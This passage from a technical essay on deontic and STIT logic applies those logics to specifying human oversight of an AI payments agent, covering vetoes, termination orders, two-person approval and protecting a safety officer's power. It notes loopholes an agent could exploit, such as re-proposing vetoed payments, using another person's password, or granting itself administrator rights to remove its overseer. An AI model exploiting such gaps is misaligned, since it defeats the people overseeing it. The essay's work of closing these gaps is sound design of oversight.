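In *Stratified action negation, a logic about travel*, Sun and Dong object instead that Broersen's α ∪ −α is the same action whatever α is. In the payments example, permission to pause or not would therefore be the same as permission to delete the logs or not. They propose taking the complement of an action only in states where the action is possible. But the two permissions are still the same if pausing and deleting are possible in the same states, and −α can again lead to states that no action can reach.

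Ju and van Eijck adopt a definition that gives similar results to Meyer's and is easier to state. Doing something other than α means following a sequence of actions that is neither the beginning nor a continuation of any sequence that counts as α. Suppose α is notifying the approver and then paying. An agent that has only notified the approver has not yet done something other than α, because it can still pay, whereas an agent that has paid first has already done something else. This definition works for duties with several steps, such as those in an emergency procedure. It uses the names and order of the actions, so two actions with the same effect remain distinct.

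### When only the final state counts

The law for permitted sequences has a more serious problem, which van der Meyden (1990), in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, raised against Meyer's approach. Read from right to left, it is

⟨α⟩P_w(β) → P_w(α;β).

If there is a way of deleting the audit logs after which paying is permitted, then the sequence of deleting the logs and then paying is permitted, even if deleting the logs is forbidden. This is because the status of a sequence depends only on whether V holds in the final state. Meyer accepts the objection and sums it up as "The end justifies the means." An agent that checked only its plan as a whole could therefore treat a forbidden step as permitted by adding a harmless step after it.

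One could try to prevent this by making violations permanent, so that V stays true whatever happens next. This would forbid deleting the logs and then paying, but it would also forbid everything else the agent did after the deletion, including notifying the safety officer and restoring the logs from a backup. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty for someone with an overdue debt. As long as the debt remained, that person would be forbidden to pay taxes, give flowers to a neighbour or even repay part of the debt.

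In 2008, Albert Anglberger argued that Meyer's logic has this consequence without any assumption that violations last. He gives the theorem again in a later paper. According to Anglberger, in *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics*, F(α) → [α]F(β) is provable, so that after a forbidden action every action is forbidden. He adds that things get worse with the axiom O(α) → P_w(α), the counterpart for actions of the principle that obligations do not conflict. The argument can go as follows:

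1. delete = delete ∪ (delete;β), because the traces that begin with a deletion followed by β are already among those that begin with a deletion.
2. Suppose F(delete). Replacing equals by equals gives F(delete ∪ (delete;β)), and the law for choices then gives F(delete;β). By the law for sequences, this is [delete]F(β).
3. β was arbitrary, so [delete]F(−β) is also true, which is the same as [delete]O(β).
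4. After a deletion, β is therefore both forbidden and obligatory. The new axiom excludes this, so no state can follow a deletion, and [delete]⊥ is true.

It follows that no possible action is forbidden. If the company forbids deleting the logs, nobody can delete them. Every norm would become a hard constraint, so a deontic logic would serve no purpose.

Meyer replies that Anglberger has dropped the condition on when a violation counts. Meyer's own system evaluates V after the first step of *delete* but after the second step of delete;β, and β determines whether the violation still holds by then. He also denies that the system allows free replacement of equal actions. This is a good defence of the 1988 logic. Anglberger's argument fails in that logic even if the replacement is allowed, because delete ∪ (delete;β) has the same significant parts as *delete*, all of them one step long. F(delete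 ∪ (delete;β)) therefore implies nothing about the second step, which is another exception to the law for choices.

But this defence makes the logic harder to use, because anyone reasoning about a policy has to check whether the usual law applies each time a choice occurs. Meyer admits that the system is intricate and less elegant than standard dynamic logic, and he notes that later work often allows only basic actions to be negated. The defence also does not address van der Meyden's formula, which Anglberger considers the more interesting problem because its proof uses only the definition of F and some basic principles of dynamic logic.

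In *Basic Action Deontic Logic*, Giordani and Canavotto argue that van der Meyden's paradox arises because the definition leaves out what happens during the action, and Anglberger's because it leaves out the state in which the agent starts. An agent that acts after a violation may be doing the best it can, even if no available action leads to a state free of violations.

### Judging the steps

The simplest repair is to check for violations during an action as well as at its end. In Ju and van Eijck's logic, an action is forbidden if every way of doing it passes through a bad state, and permitted if some way passes only through good ones. The starting state does not count. Deleting the logs and then restoring them is now forbidden, as it should be. However, notifying the safety officer while the logs are still missing is also forbidden, because it ends in a bad state.

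Another repair compares the state before an action with the state after it. Meyer developed it with Frank Dignum and Roel Wieringa in 1994. An action that takes a good state to a bad one is a deterioration, and one that takes a bad state to a good one is an improvement. An action that leaves V unchanged is "deontically indifferent". Notifying the safety officer while the logs are missing is therefore indifferent rather than forbidden. But deleting and then restoring the logs, taken as a single sequence, begins and ends in a good state, so it is indifferent as well.

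In van der Meyden's models, each one-step transition is either permitted or not, and a sequence of transitions is permitted if all its steps are. His logic has two kinds of permission. Weak permission requires at least one permitted way of doing the action. Strong permission, written π(α, p), requires every way of doing α that ends with p true to be permitted. If *logged* means "the logs are intact", π(pause, logged) permits every way of pausing that leaves the logs intact. This avoids the earlier problem with strong permission, which also permitted pausing while deleting the logs.

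The table shows how these approaches treat two test cases. A state is bad if the logs are missing. The company has marked deletion as a forbidden step and notification as a permitted one.

| What determines the status | Delete the logs, then restore them | Notify the safety officer while the logs are missing |
|---|---|---|
| the final state | permitted | forbidden |
| every state after the start | forbidden | forbidden |
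| the change from the first state to the last | indifferent | indifferent |
| each step | forbidden | permitted |

Only the last row is right in both cases. Marking steps also allows for norms that depend on how someone reaches a state. For example, the company might require an e-mail to the approver when a chat message would lead to exactly the same state. With Meyer's definition, a duty to send the e-mail makes V true after the chat message and therefore also after the e-mail, so the agent would break a norm by doing its duty. Similarly, the operator and an intruder with her password can leave the agent in the same paused state, though only the operator was allowed to pause it. The state could record who did what, but it is simpler to mark the two steps differently.

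### Permitted steps from good states

Marks on steps alone are not enough either, since many oversight rules concern states. For example, a rule might say that the approver must have been notified of any large payment that has gone out. This rule doesn't name an action, so a specifier who could only mark steps would have to find every action that could break it and forbid each one separately.

Sergot (2004) added both kinds of mark to C+, a language for describing the effects of actions and the persistence of facts, and later developed the approach with Robert Craven. They colour acceptable states and steps green and the rest red. The colours obey the *green-green-green constraint*: a green step from a green state always leads to a green state. In the notation of Kulicki and colleagues, which writes 0: for the state where a step starts and 1: for the state where it ends, this is equivalent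 to

(0:green ∧ 1:red) → red.

Any step from a good state to a bad one is forbidden. This constraint keeps the sensible part of Meyer's idea, that an action is bad if it leads to something bad, but does not make everything an agent does after a violation count as bad.

An oversight specification needs this combination. If the company colours the states that break the notice rule red, the constraint forbids the agent to pay the €24,000 invoice without notice, so the company doesn't need a separate rule for that payment. The company can also forbid particular steps directly, such as any payment during a pause. A run that starts in a good state and contains only permitted steps never enters a bad state, so software can check that such a run stays in good states by checking the agent's actions one at a time.

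The approach also makes obligation easier to define. A type of step is obligatory in a state if every permitted step from there is of that type. Refraining from it means taking an available step of another type, so the logic needs no special theory of negation. If two duties conflict, every available step is forbidden, but the logic remains consistent. However, these duties cover only one step at a time. A duty to suspend, then notify, then wait would have to be split into separate duties, with the state recording how far the agent had got. Kulicki and colleagues say that colouring whole paths would give more precision, but they do not do so.

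The green-green-green constraint does not apply to steps from a bad state. In one of Kulicki and colleagues' examples, a woman has £10,000 in cash and an overdue debt of £20,000. She can either buy a car or pay off half the debt. Both steps start and end in a bad state, so the constraint forbids neither. Kulicki and colleagues offer an optional second constraint under which, if a permitted step leads from a bad state to a good one, any step that leaves things bad is forbidden. This does not help with the debt, which she cannot clear in one step. In other cases it may be too strict. Suppose the agent has paid the €8,000 invoice during a pause and can put this right by recalling the money. The second constraint would forbid the agent from notifying the operator first. It is probably better to write explicit duties for the agent after each kind of violation.

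If every option is bad, a specification with only two colours gives little guidance. Anglberger proposes degrees of violation. In his example, the pilot of a plane that is about to crash can either attempt a crash landing, which may save some passengers, or do nothing. He defines an action as forbidden if it may lead to a violation, refraining from it is possible, and refraining may turn out better than the best possible result of the action. Doing nothing is therefore forbidden, but attempting the landing is not. A company could use these degrees to treat a late payment as a less serious violation than a payment to a fraudster, though it would have to decide on the ranking in advance.

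The green-green-green constraint can also assign blame wrongly. Kulicki and colleagues describe a builder who works safely but may or may not finish by the deadline. If the deadline passes with the work unfinished, the state is bad, so the constraint forbids the builder's step, even though it was safe. The same could happen to the payments agent if it sent a notice with a large payment and the mail server lost the notice. In earlier work, Sergot and Craven gave each party its own colours, so that a state with an unpaid debt is bad under the debtor's colours but not under anyone else's. The lost notice could then count against whoever runs the mail server rather than the agent, provided the specification names the party responsible for each step.

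## Who starts an action and who can block it

The formulas of the payments policy specify acts but not who performs them. *Actor-Oriented System Specification with Dynamic Logic* (Meyer and Wieringa, 1991) adds *actors* to dynamic logic by prefixing an event with its initiator, so user:start is a start by the user and agent:start is a start by the agent.

Wieringa and Meyer (1993), in *Actors, actions, and initiative in normative system specification*, revised the logic and gave each actor separate violation markers. Write V(x:α) for "x has wrongly done α" and V(x:−α) for "x has wrongly failed to do α". The definitions of the norms then resemble Meyer's earlier ones:

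- F(x:α) is [x:α]V(x:α).
- P_w(x:α) is ¬F(x:α).
- O(x:α) is [−x:α]V(x:−α).

In their library example, a person may borrow a book if and only if that person is a member with no overdue books. The company's rule about starting tasks can have the same form, for every actor x:

P_w(x:start) ↔ User(x).

Read from left to right, this means that only a user may start a task, and from right to left, that every user may do so in at least one way. If the operator starts a task, V(operator:start) becomes true, which records who broke the rule and which rule it was. The company could instead make it impossible for anyone but a user to start a task with ¬User(x) → [x:start]⊥. Wieringa and Meyer use a similar formula to prevent anyone but the first person in the queue from borrowing a reserved book. The company can also now add F(agent:resume), so that an agent breaks a rule if it lifts its own suspension.

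A duty can also name the agent who must fulfil it. Anyone who reviews a payment fulfils O(review), even the agent that proposed it. O(approver:review) requires the approver to review the payment, because −approver:review covers every step in which the approver does not review it, even if someone else does.

### Who makes the choice

Meyer and Wieringa also record who chooses between two acts, which may not be the person who performs them. They start from an example by the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which an observer pushes buttons on a machine. If both buttons work, the observer chooses between them. If the machine blocks one, the machine makes the choice, although the observer still pushes the button. Similarly, if an agent's software disables the "reject" button on an approval screen, the agent makes the choice, even though the approver clicks "approve".

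In the 1993 version, x:(α ⊕ β) means that x chooses between α and β, while α + β means that the specifier leaves open which act happens.

| Expression | Who decides | When it is weakly permitted |
|---|---|---|
| approver:approve + approver:reject | left open | if and only if at least one option is |
| agent:(approver:approve ⊕ approver:reject) | the agent | if and only if at least one option is |
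| approver:(approver:approve ⊕ approver:reject) | the approver | only if both options are |

The last row gives weak permission the free choice reading it lacked before. The middle row is a problem for oversight because, if an imposed choice is permitted whenever one of its options is, the company cannot forbid the agent from deciding for the approver without also forbidding the approver from approving and from rejecting.

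Wieringa and Meyer's second model avoids this by treating choosing as a separate act that comes before the chosen act. The agent picks "approve" from the two options, and then the approver approves. The company can forbid the agent's pick and leave both options open to the approver. Wieringa and Meyer add axioms under which a person may choose freely between two acts if and only if that person may do each of them.

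### Seeing to it that something happens

Dynamic logic can express what follows from a named act, such as approver:veto, but it has no simple way to express that the approver can stop a payment by some unspecified act. *STIT* logic, short for "seeing to it that", describes what people bring about without naming their acts.

In STIT logic, time is a tree of *moments* that branches towards the future. A *history* is a complete path through the tree, and many histories can pass through one moment. At each moment, a party's available *choices* divide those histories into groups. By choosing, the party confines the future to one group, but which history in the group comes about may depend on other people. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) describes agency as this ability to restrict the possible histories. The basic operators are:

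- □φ is true if φ is true in every history through the present moment.
- ◇φ is true if φ is true in at least one of them.
- [i]φ, "i sees to it that φ", is true if φ is true in every history in the group that i has chosen.

The square brackets now contain a party instead of an action. If *sent* means that the money goes out in the present step, [approver]¬sent is true when the approver's choice guarantees that it does not, and ◇[approver]¬sent is true when he has such a choice. Anything inevitable counts as guaranteed by every party, so if the bank is closed and no payment is possible, [approver]¬sent is true even if the approver is asleep. A specifier who wants to count only what the approver brings about can add ¬□¬sent, which means that the payment could have gone out.

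### An approver who may veto but need not

A permission can allow an agent to guarantee a result or only to leave it possible. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, introduces the difference with two factories on a river. The small one, upstream, may dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the two together dump more than 100. If the large factory dumps 20 grams, the fish survive whatever the small one does, so its action *ensures* their survival. If the large factory dumps 60 grams, the fish survive only if the small one dumps no more than 40, so its action *admits of* their survival.

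Each kind of permission can also be weak or strong, which makes four kinds in all. Suppose a payment of €12,000 is waiting for the approver's decision, and the safety officer could terminate the run in the same step. Let *stopped* mean that the approver or the safety officer has prevented the payment.

| Formula | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| WE_approver(stopped) | some permitted action ensures that the payment is stopped | he may veto |
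| WA_approver(¬stopped) | some permitted action leaves it possible that the payment goes ahead | he may let it pass |
| SE_approver(stopped) | every action that ensures that the payment is stopped is permitted | he may also cut the agent off from the bank |
| SA_approver(stopped) | every action that leaves it possible that the payment is stopped is permitted | he may do almost anything, since the safety officer might terminate the run |

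"The approver may veto but need not" is the conjunction of the first two formulas. If the company required him to veto, say because the supplier was under investigation, the second formula would be false. He does not have permission to *ensure* that the payment goes ahead, because the safety officer can still prevent it. Strong permission allows too much here, for much the same reason that strong permission to pause the agent included pausing it while deleting the logs.

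The distinction also matters for rules about the agent. Shi imagines a city that permits the large factory to dump any amount as long as the fish are not killed. On one reading the limit is 100 grams, since the small factory might dump nothing. On the other it is 40 grams, which is safe whatever the small factory dumps. A company that lets its agent pay invoices "as long as no supplier is paid twice" has written a similarly ambiguous rule if an accountant sometimes pays invoices by hand. On the first reading, the agent may pay an invoice if the accountant might not be paying it too. Even SE_agent(¬paidTwice) does not rule this out, because it permits the safe actions without forbidding the others. The company needs ¬WA_agent(paidTwice), which means that no permitted action leaves a double payment possible.

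Shi proves that none of the four permissions can be defined from the other three, so a language with a single operator for "may" cannot express them all. The logic covers only one step at a time, so it leaves out cases like Shi's example of a child who may eat one ice cream a day, where eating one in the morning affects what is permitted in the afternoon. A veto also affects what the agent may do next.

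### Why a veto takes more than one step

STIT logics usually include a condition called *independence of agents*. Under this condition, as *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) defines it, one party's choice never takes away an option that another party has at the same moment. Every combination of simultaneous choices must therefore be possible. For two parties, the axiom is

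◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[j]ψ → ◇([i]φ ∧ [j]ψ).

Suppose the agent can pay the €12,000 and the approver can veto the payment in the same step.

| | Approver waits | Approver vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays** | the money goes out | ? |
| **Agent waits** | no payment | no payment |

Independence requires at least one history in the cell with the question mark. If the money goes out in that history, the veto has failed. If it does not, the agent was never able to pay, only to try. In formulas:

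1. Suppose ◇[agent]sent and ◇[approver]¬sent.
2. By independence, ◇([agent]sent ∧ [approver]¬sent).
3. Whatever a party sees to is true, so ◇(sent ∧ ¬sent), which is impossible.

Under the independence assumption, if the agent can guarantee a payment in a given step, nobody else can prevent it in that step. An engineer may build this assumption into a model without noticing. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) represents each party as a separate automaton and then combines them, which guarantees independence.

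The company could limit the agent to submitting payments and have the bank's software release the money at the end of the step if nobody has vetoed. This is consistent with independence. But if the agent submits the payment in the same step as the veto, the approver has to decide on a payment he has not yet seen. For the veto to be informed, the agent must therefore propose the payment in an earlier step. If the agent is to make the payment itself, it must do so in a later step. Independence applies only to simultaneous choices, so a veto between these two steps can forbid or remove a choice the agent would otherwise have had.

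Another way to avoid clashes is to let only one party act at a time. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) does this in a logic where each decision point belongs to a single agent, who ought to take the action with the best expected outcome given what that agent knows. This would suit an approver who is unsure whether an invoice is genuine. It could not represent the safety officer terminating the run while the approver is deciding, because the logic does not cover simultaneous actions.

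### A protocol for a €12,000 payment

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, add duties and time to STIT logic. Time consists of numbered stages. Two histories share a moment at a given stage if they were in the same states at all earlier stages. Among the actions available to each party at a moment, at least one is allowed. The language has □, [i] and an operator [Agt] for what all parties together see to, as well as three new operators:

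- O_iφ is true if φ is true in every history through the moment in which i takes an allowed action.
- Xφ is true if φ is true at the next stage.
- U(φ, ψ) is true if φ is true now or at some later stage, and ψ is true at every stage from now until then.

The dual of O_i expresses weak permission. ¬O_i¬φ is true if some allowed action of i leaves φ possible, which matches Shi's weak permission to admit φ. ¬O_i¬[i]φ is true if some allowed action of i guarantees φ, which matches Shi's weak permission to ensure φ. Since every allowed action is available, permission to guarantee something implies the ability to guarantee it. In this logic, an approver whose console has lost its connection therefore has no permission to veto.

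Here is the three-step protocol in this language. *Propose*, *veto* and *sent* describe what happens in the current step. *Open* means the approver has notice of the payment and can still veto it, and *cleared* means the time for a veto has passed without one. Each formula holds at every stage of every history.

| Step | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | propose ↔ Xopen | a proposal opens the window for a veto, and nothing else does |
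| Window | open → ¬O_approver¬[approver]veto | the approver may veto |
| Window | open → ¬O_approver¬[approver]¬veto | he may also let the payment pass |
| Window | (open ∧ ¬veto) ↔ Xcleared | the payment is cleared if and only if the window passes without a veto |
| Execution | cleared → ¬O_agent¬[agent]sent | the agent may make a cleared payment |
| Any | ¬cleared → O_agent¬sent | the agent must not make any other |

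At stage 0, the agent proposes the payment. At stage 1, the veto window is open and the agent must wait. If the approver vetoes, the payment is not cleared at stage 2 and the agent must not make it. If he does nothing, the agent may pay at stage 2.

The protocol has two gaps. First, after a veto, the agent can keep proposing the same payment until the approver misses one, so the company should limit repeat proposals. Second, the agent can guarantee that a cleared payment is sent at stage 2, so by independence not even the safety officer can guarantee to stop it in that step. If the company wants termination to work up to the last moment, it should replace the execution formula with cleared → ¬O_agent¬sent. The agent may then try to pay, but the formula no longer implies that it can succeed whatever the safety officer does.

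### Duties that the present step cannot change

Rong and Ding assume that what each party ought to do at a moment is fixed, whatever anyone does at that moment. The axiom is

O_iφ → □O_iφ.

They argue that the histories through a moment have been identical so far, so a party cannot tell them apart. It would be unreasonable to give the party different duties in different histories.

This is a second reason to separate the veto from the payment. Suppose the company wants a veto to bind the agent immediately and writes veto → O_agent¬sent. Then:

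1. If the approver can veto now, ◇veto is true.
2. The rule holds in every history, so ◇O_agent¬sent is true.
3. Duties are the same in every history through the moment, so O_agent¬sent is true.

The agent must therefore not pay in any step in which the approver *could* veto, even if he does not. The rule should be veto → XO_agent¬sent, so that the duty not to pay begins in the next step. The protocol has this effect because a veto keeps *cleared* false at the next stage. Under this rule, the approver's veto is a power in Hohfeld's sense, since it determines what the agent must do next.

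If the agent pays at stage 1, just as the approver vetoes, it violates the general ban on uncleared payments. The veto comes too late to make a difference, so without that ban the agent would have done nothing wrong.

The assumption seems reasonable for software, where an order takes time to arrive, but it makes the length of a step important. If a step lasts an hour, an agent that makes a payment fifty minutes after a veto may still count as acting at the same time as the veto. A step should probably be no longer than the time a message takes to reach the agent.

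The window can last for many steps. U(closed, O_agent¬sent) is true if the window eventually closes and the agent must not pay at any stage before then. The company should therefore tie *closed* to a clock and not to the approver's reply, which might never come.

### Two-person approval

If nobody responds, a payment goes through under a veto rule but not under an approval rule. Suppose payments over €50,000 need signatures from both the approver and the finance director. In Wieringa and Meyer's notation, the joint act is approver:sign & director:sign.

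The 1991 version can also label whoever controls the combination. In agent:(approver:sign & director:sign), the agent arranges for the two signatures to occur together. The label is useful if the company worries that its agent might rush two people into signing, but the 1993 version omits it. As in Meyer's logic without actors, a joint act is permitted only if both parts are, whoever arranges it. If the director may not sign because his brother owns the supplier, the joint approval is also forbidden.

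In STIT logic, what the two people can guarantee together depends on their combined choices. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) calls this condition *additivity*, meaning that a group's choice consists of its members' individual choices "and no more". Let *approved* mean that both people sign in the present step. If each of them can refuse to sign, then ◇[approver]¬approved and ◇[director]¬approved are both true. By independence, neither can then guarantee approval alone, so giving each person a veto is enough to ensure that approval requires both people.

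Rong and Ding's language has operators for single parties and for everyone together, but not for a pair. [Agt]approved would be true even if approval also needed the user's consent. The specifier can get round this with two propositions, *signedA* for the approver's signature and *signedD* for the director's, and the formula

approved ↔ (signedA ∧ signedD).

The choices [approver]signedA and [director]signedD then guarantee approval, whatever the user does. If the signatures come on different days, the state has to keep a record of the first one until the second arrives.

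Duties also have to be individual. Rong and Ding considered a single "ought" for all parties, which could require coordinated acts, but decided that the law should not need it. Here the approver cannot have a duty to see to it that the payment is approved, because the director can always refuse, so the company can only give each of them a duty to sign.

All of this requires two different people. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) states that each name in its language stands for a distinct agent, but a payment system usually checks accounts. If the AI agent has the director's password, the formulas for two-person approval may all be true of the accounts even though only the approver has agreed.

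## Powers to change what an agent must do

Suppose the safety officer orders the agent to terminate a run halfway through a task. A payment that the agent was permitted to make before the order would now breach its duty to halt, even though the invoice, supplier and bank are the same. The order is an exercise of a power because it created that duty.

The agent could also be given a standing duty to halt *if ordered*, written ordered → O(halted), so that the order only makes the condition true. This formula gives the right result for the agent, but it treats the order like any other trigger, such as a change in a supplier's bank details, and leaves out who can give the order, withdraw it or lose the ability to give it. *The Order of Physical Law* (2025) distinguishes a change in a legal state from a change in the legal relation behind it. Someone who walks off another person's land stops trespassing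 but still has a duty not to trespass. If the owner gives permission to enter, the duty itself ends. The safety officer's order, like the owner's permission, changes the duty.

### Permission to create a duty

Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl developed the best-known formal theory of Hohfeld's scheme in the 1960s and 1970s. It combines standard deontic logic with an operator for seeing to it that something happens, written Do here, and lists every combination that can hold between two people. Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, reports that Kanger's method turned four of Hohfeld's relations into 26, and that Lindahl's more precise version has 127. These lists cover duties and privileges but not powers. Lindahl treated power separately, as a kind of permission. On his definition, the safety officer has the power to make the agent halt if she may see to it that the agent ought to halt:

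P(Do_officer O(Do_agent halted)).

Treating power as a form of permission needs no new operators, and the laws of permission carry over to power. But as Makinson (1986) objected in *On the formal representation of rights relations*, being able to change someone's duty is different from being allowed to change it. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, reports Makinson's point that someone who acts without permission can expect a sanction, whereas someone who acts without power has not really done the act.

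Suppose the finance director has told the safety officer not to terminate a run on the last day of the quarter without ringing him first. That day she sees the agent paying a fraudster and terminates the run without ringing. Lindahl's definition makes power depend on permission, so she had no power to terminate the run, and the agent could go on paying the fraudster. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) explains that eFLINT, a programming language for norms, avoids this problem by treating power and permission as separate concepts.

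### Acts that count as orders

In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot defined institutional power through acts that *count as* other acts. When a registrar says certain words, the institution of marriage treats the utterance as marrying the couple. Jones and Sergot express this with a special conditional, ⇒, which carries the name of the institution. The company could have the rule

Do_officer pressed ⇒_company Do_officer ordered,

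which means that if the officer presses the red button, this counts in the company as her ordering the agent to terminate. The rule names the officer, so an intruder who presses the same button has not given an order.

Markovich thinks this captures a slightly different notion of power. A counts-as rule depends on general acceptance within an institution, while Hohfeld's power is a relation between particular parties. She points out that US states can summon their citizens for jury service but cannot impose that duty on her, because she is Hungarian. Similarly, the safety officer's button does not change the duties of the bank's own agents. Someone writing a specification probably needs both a counts-as rule to settle which physical events are orders and an account of whose duties an order changes.

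### Ranking states and acts

*Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences* (Dong and Roy, 2021) treats an act that changes norms as an operation that turns one model into another. The method comes from logics of knowledge, where the operation represents someone learning something.

Their models contain states, facts and, for each party, a grouping of the states that shows what the party sees to, much as in STIT logic. Each ordered pair of parties also has a ranking of the states. With *a* for the agent and *c* for the company, w ≤_ac v means that v is at least as good as w as far as the agent's duties to the company are concerned. Two states may be equal, and some may be unranked. In a finite model, duties work as follows:

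- O_ac(ψ/φ), "given φ, the agent owes it to the company that ψ", is true in a state w if ψ is true in all the best φ-states among those at least as good as w.
- O_ac ψ is the same without the condition φ.

The company has a claim that the agent halt if O_ac Do_agent halted is true.

A second model describes the norm-changing acts. Each act has a precondition, as a sale requires the seller to own the goods, and postconditions, which settle the facts afterwards. The acts also have a ranking for each pair of parties. Dong and Roy warn that a higher act is not a better one. Ranking one act above another only means that states where the higher act applies end up above states where the lower one applies. The update combines the two models:

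- The new states are the pairs (w, e) in which the precondition of act e is true in state w.
- (w, e) ≤ (w′, e′) if e ranks strictly below e′, or if e and e′ rank equally and w ≤ w′.
- A fact is true in (w, e) if the postcondition that e assigns to it was true in w.
- What each party sees to by its non-legal actions stays the same.

The ranking of the acts takes priority over the old ranking of the states, which only breaks ties.

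### Terminating a run and cancelling the order

The payments example needs only two states, one in which the agent carries on and one in which it has halted. The agent determines which state holds. Since the user has started a task, the agent has a duty to the company to carry on, so the halted state ranks lower.

The termination order consists of two acts that change no facts. Act t₁ has the precondition ¬halted, act t₂ has the precondition halted, and t₁ ranks below t₂. After the update, the state in which the agent has not halted therefore ranks below the state in which it has, whatever the old ranking was. The chief executive, the officer's superior, can cancel the order with two acts that have the same preconditions and the opposite ranking.

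| Stage | Higher state | What the agent owes the company |
|---|---|---|
| before the order | carrying on | to carry on |
| after the officer's order | halted | to halt |
| after the chief executive's cancellation | carrying on | to carry on |

Write [officer, t₁]φ for "if t₁ can be performed, φ is true afterwards" and ⟨officer, t₁⟩φ for "t₁ can be performed, and φ is true afterwards". While the agent is running,

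⟨officer, t₁⟩O_ac Do_agent halted

is true. This describes what the order would do, so the officer has the power even if she never uses it.

In Dong and Roy's example, a parking officer, John, confirms that a driver, Ivy, has parked without a permit, which gives her a duty to pay a fine. Dong and Roy leave John's two acts unranked, which removes all links between Ivy's actual state and the others. What she ought to do then depends only on her actual state, and the postcondition makes that a state in which she pays. But everything else that is true in that state also becomes obligatory, including parking without a permit. Dong and Roy acknowledge this and trace it to a law of their static logic, O_ac(φ/φ), which other logics of the same type share. If the termination order were modelled the same way, a running agent would acquire a duty to keep running. Ranking t₁ below t₂ avoids this.

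John's superior, Mary, can cancel the ticket. Dong and Roy say this restores the original model. But they leave Mary's acts unranked too, and under their update rule unranked acts cannot restore the links that John cut. The cancellation works if the act that applies to illegal parking ranks below the other.

Some orders are harder to undo. Suppose the agent had been free either to carry on or to halt, so the two states were ranked equally. The termination order would still rank the halted state above the other, but no later update that leaves the facts unchanged could make them equal again. Equality requires a link in each direction, with each state ranked at least as high as the other. After the order, only one link remains. A later update either keeps that link or sets a single new one by ranking one act above another, so it never supplies both. A company that wants to be able to cancel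 any order fully might do better to store the earlier ranking and return to it.

### Two definitions of power

Dong and Roy first define a *global* version of power and immunity. Let T be any normative position, such as the agent's duty to halt.

- A party has a power regarding T if at least one of its acts can be performed and T is true afterwards.
- The parties to T have an immunity against that party if it has no such act.

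This makes the definition of power too broad. The agent has a duty not to delete the logs, and the officer's termination order leaves that duty in place. Because the duty holds after one of her acts, the global definition gives her a power regarding it, even though she cannot affect it. The definition of immunity has the opposite problem. If the user's only available act would abolish the duty to keep the logs, none of his acts results in that duty, so the company counts as immune against him even though he can abolish it.

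The *local* version requires a real change. In a situation where T is true:

- A party has a power regarding T if at least one of its acts can be performed and T is false afterwards.
- The parties to T have an immunity against that party if T is still true after every act it can perform.

When a statement T is false, a party has the power to establish T if one of its acts would make T true. For example, the safety officer can establish the agent's duty to halt by ordering it to halt, and the chief executive can then cancel that duty.

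Under the local definition, nobody can simultaneously have a power to establish a position and a power to cancel it, because the position would have to be both false and true. Refraining from giving an order is therefore different from having a power to give the opposite order. To represent refraining, Dong and Roy add an act that is always possible and is not ranked against the other acts, which leaves a copy of the old model beside the new one.

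The drawback of the local definition is that it describes particular situations, while oversight rules are usually general. If the policy gives the safety officer the power to terminate any run, the specifier has to require the formula to hold in every state where a run is under way and no termination order is in force.

### A valid order that its issuer was told not to give

German agency law illustrates the difference between legal ability and permission. Suppose a householder asks someone to buy supplies for her and to spend no more than €500, and the buyer spends €600 at a shop. The sale is valid and the householder owes the shop €600, but the buyer has broken the contract with her. The limit applies only between the householder and the buyer, and the law protects the shop from having to investigate it.

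The safety officer who failed to ring the finance director is in the same position as the buyer. Dong and Roy's language cannot directly express whether a norm-changing act is permitted, so they add a violation marker and define permission as Meyer did. The company can give the officer a marker of her own, V_officer, and add a postcondition to both parts of the order: V_officer becomes true if it is the last day of the quarter and she has not rung. If she orders termination that day without ringing:

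- ⟨officer, t₁⟩O_ac Do_agent halted is true, so her order binds the agent.
- ⟨officer, t₁⟩¬V_officer is false, so she was not permitted to give it.

On any other day, both formulas are true if she has broken no other rule. Weak and strong permission are equivalent for orders she can give, because each update has exactly one result.

German law makes an exception if the shop colluded with the buyer or should have known about the limit. A company should be wary of copying this exception for its agent. If a stop order bound the agent only when it had no reason to suspect that the officer was breaching instructions, the agent would have to assess those instructions before halting, and a mistaken or badly trained agent could find a reason to carry on. A safer rule is that the order binds the agent even if the officer breached instructions, and the company deals with the officer later.

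### Protecting the safety officer's power

The officer's power is itself a normative position, so other parties may be able to change it. Suppose the order also has the precondition that she is in post. Let Power stand for the formula ⟨officer, t₁⟩O_ac Do_agent halted, and consider a state in which the agent is running and she has not yet given an order. She has an immunity against the agent if Power is true and

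[agent, e]Power

is true for every norm-changing act e of the agent. An agent with authority to edit the company's list of roles would break this condition, since it could remove her from her post and the order's precondition would then be false. Similar formulas would protect her against the user and the operator.

The condition covers only one act at a time. Suppose the agent cannot edit the list of roles but can make itself an administrator, and administrators can edit the list. No single act available to the agent affects the officer's power, so she has the immunity, but she loses it once the agent becomes an administrator. The company should therefore require the immunity in every state the agent can bring about, not only in the state where the run begins.

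Who holds which power is also an input to the logic. Dong and Roy label each set of acts with a party, but they describe the label as a reminder with no role in the mathematics. If a specifier assigned the officer's acts to the agent by mistake, the logic would calculate the consequences without revealing the error. Dong and Roy also leave out the physical acts that give rise to orders, which a counts-as rule would add.

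### Announcements, programs and branching time

Markovich's account also changes the model, but by deleting states. A legal statement, such as an order, removes every state in which the speaker does not make it, and a power exists if the other party's new position holds in the remaining states. Suppose there are two acceptable states. In one, the officer gives no order and the agent carries on. In the other, she gives an order and the agent halts. The agent has no duty to halt, since it carries on in one of them. The order deletes that state, so the agent then has a duty to halt.

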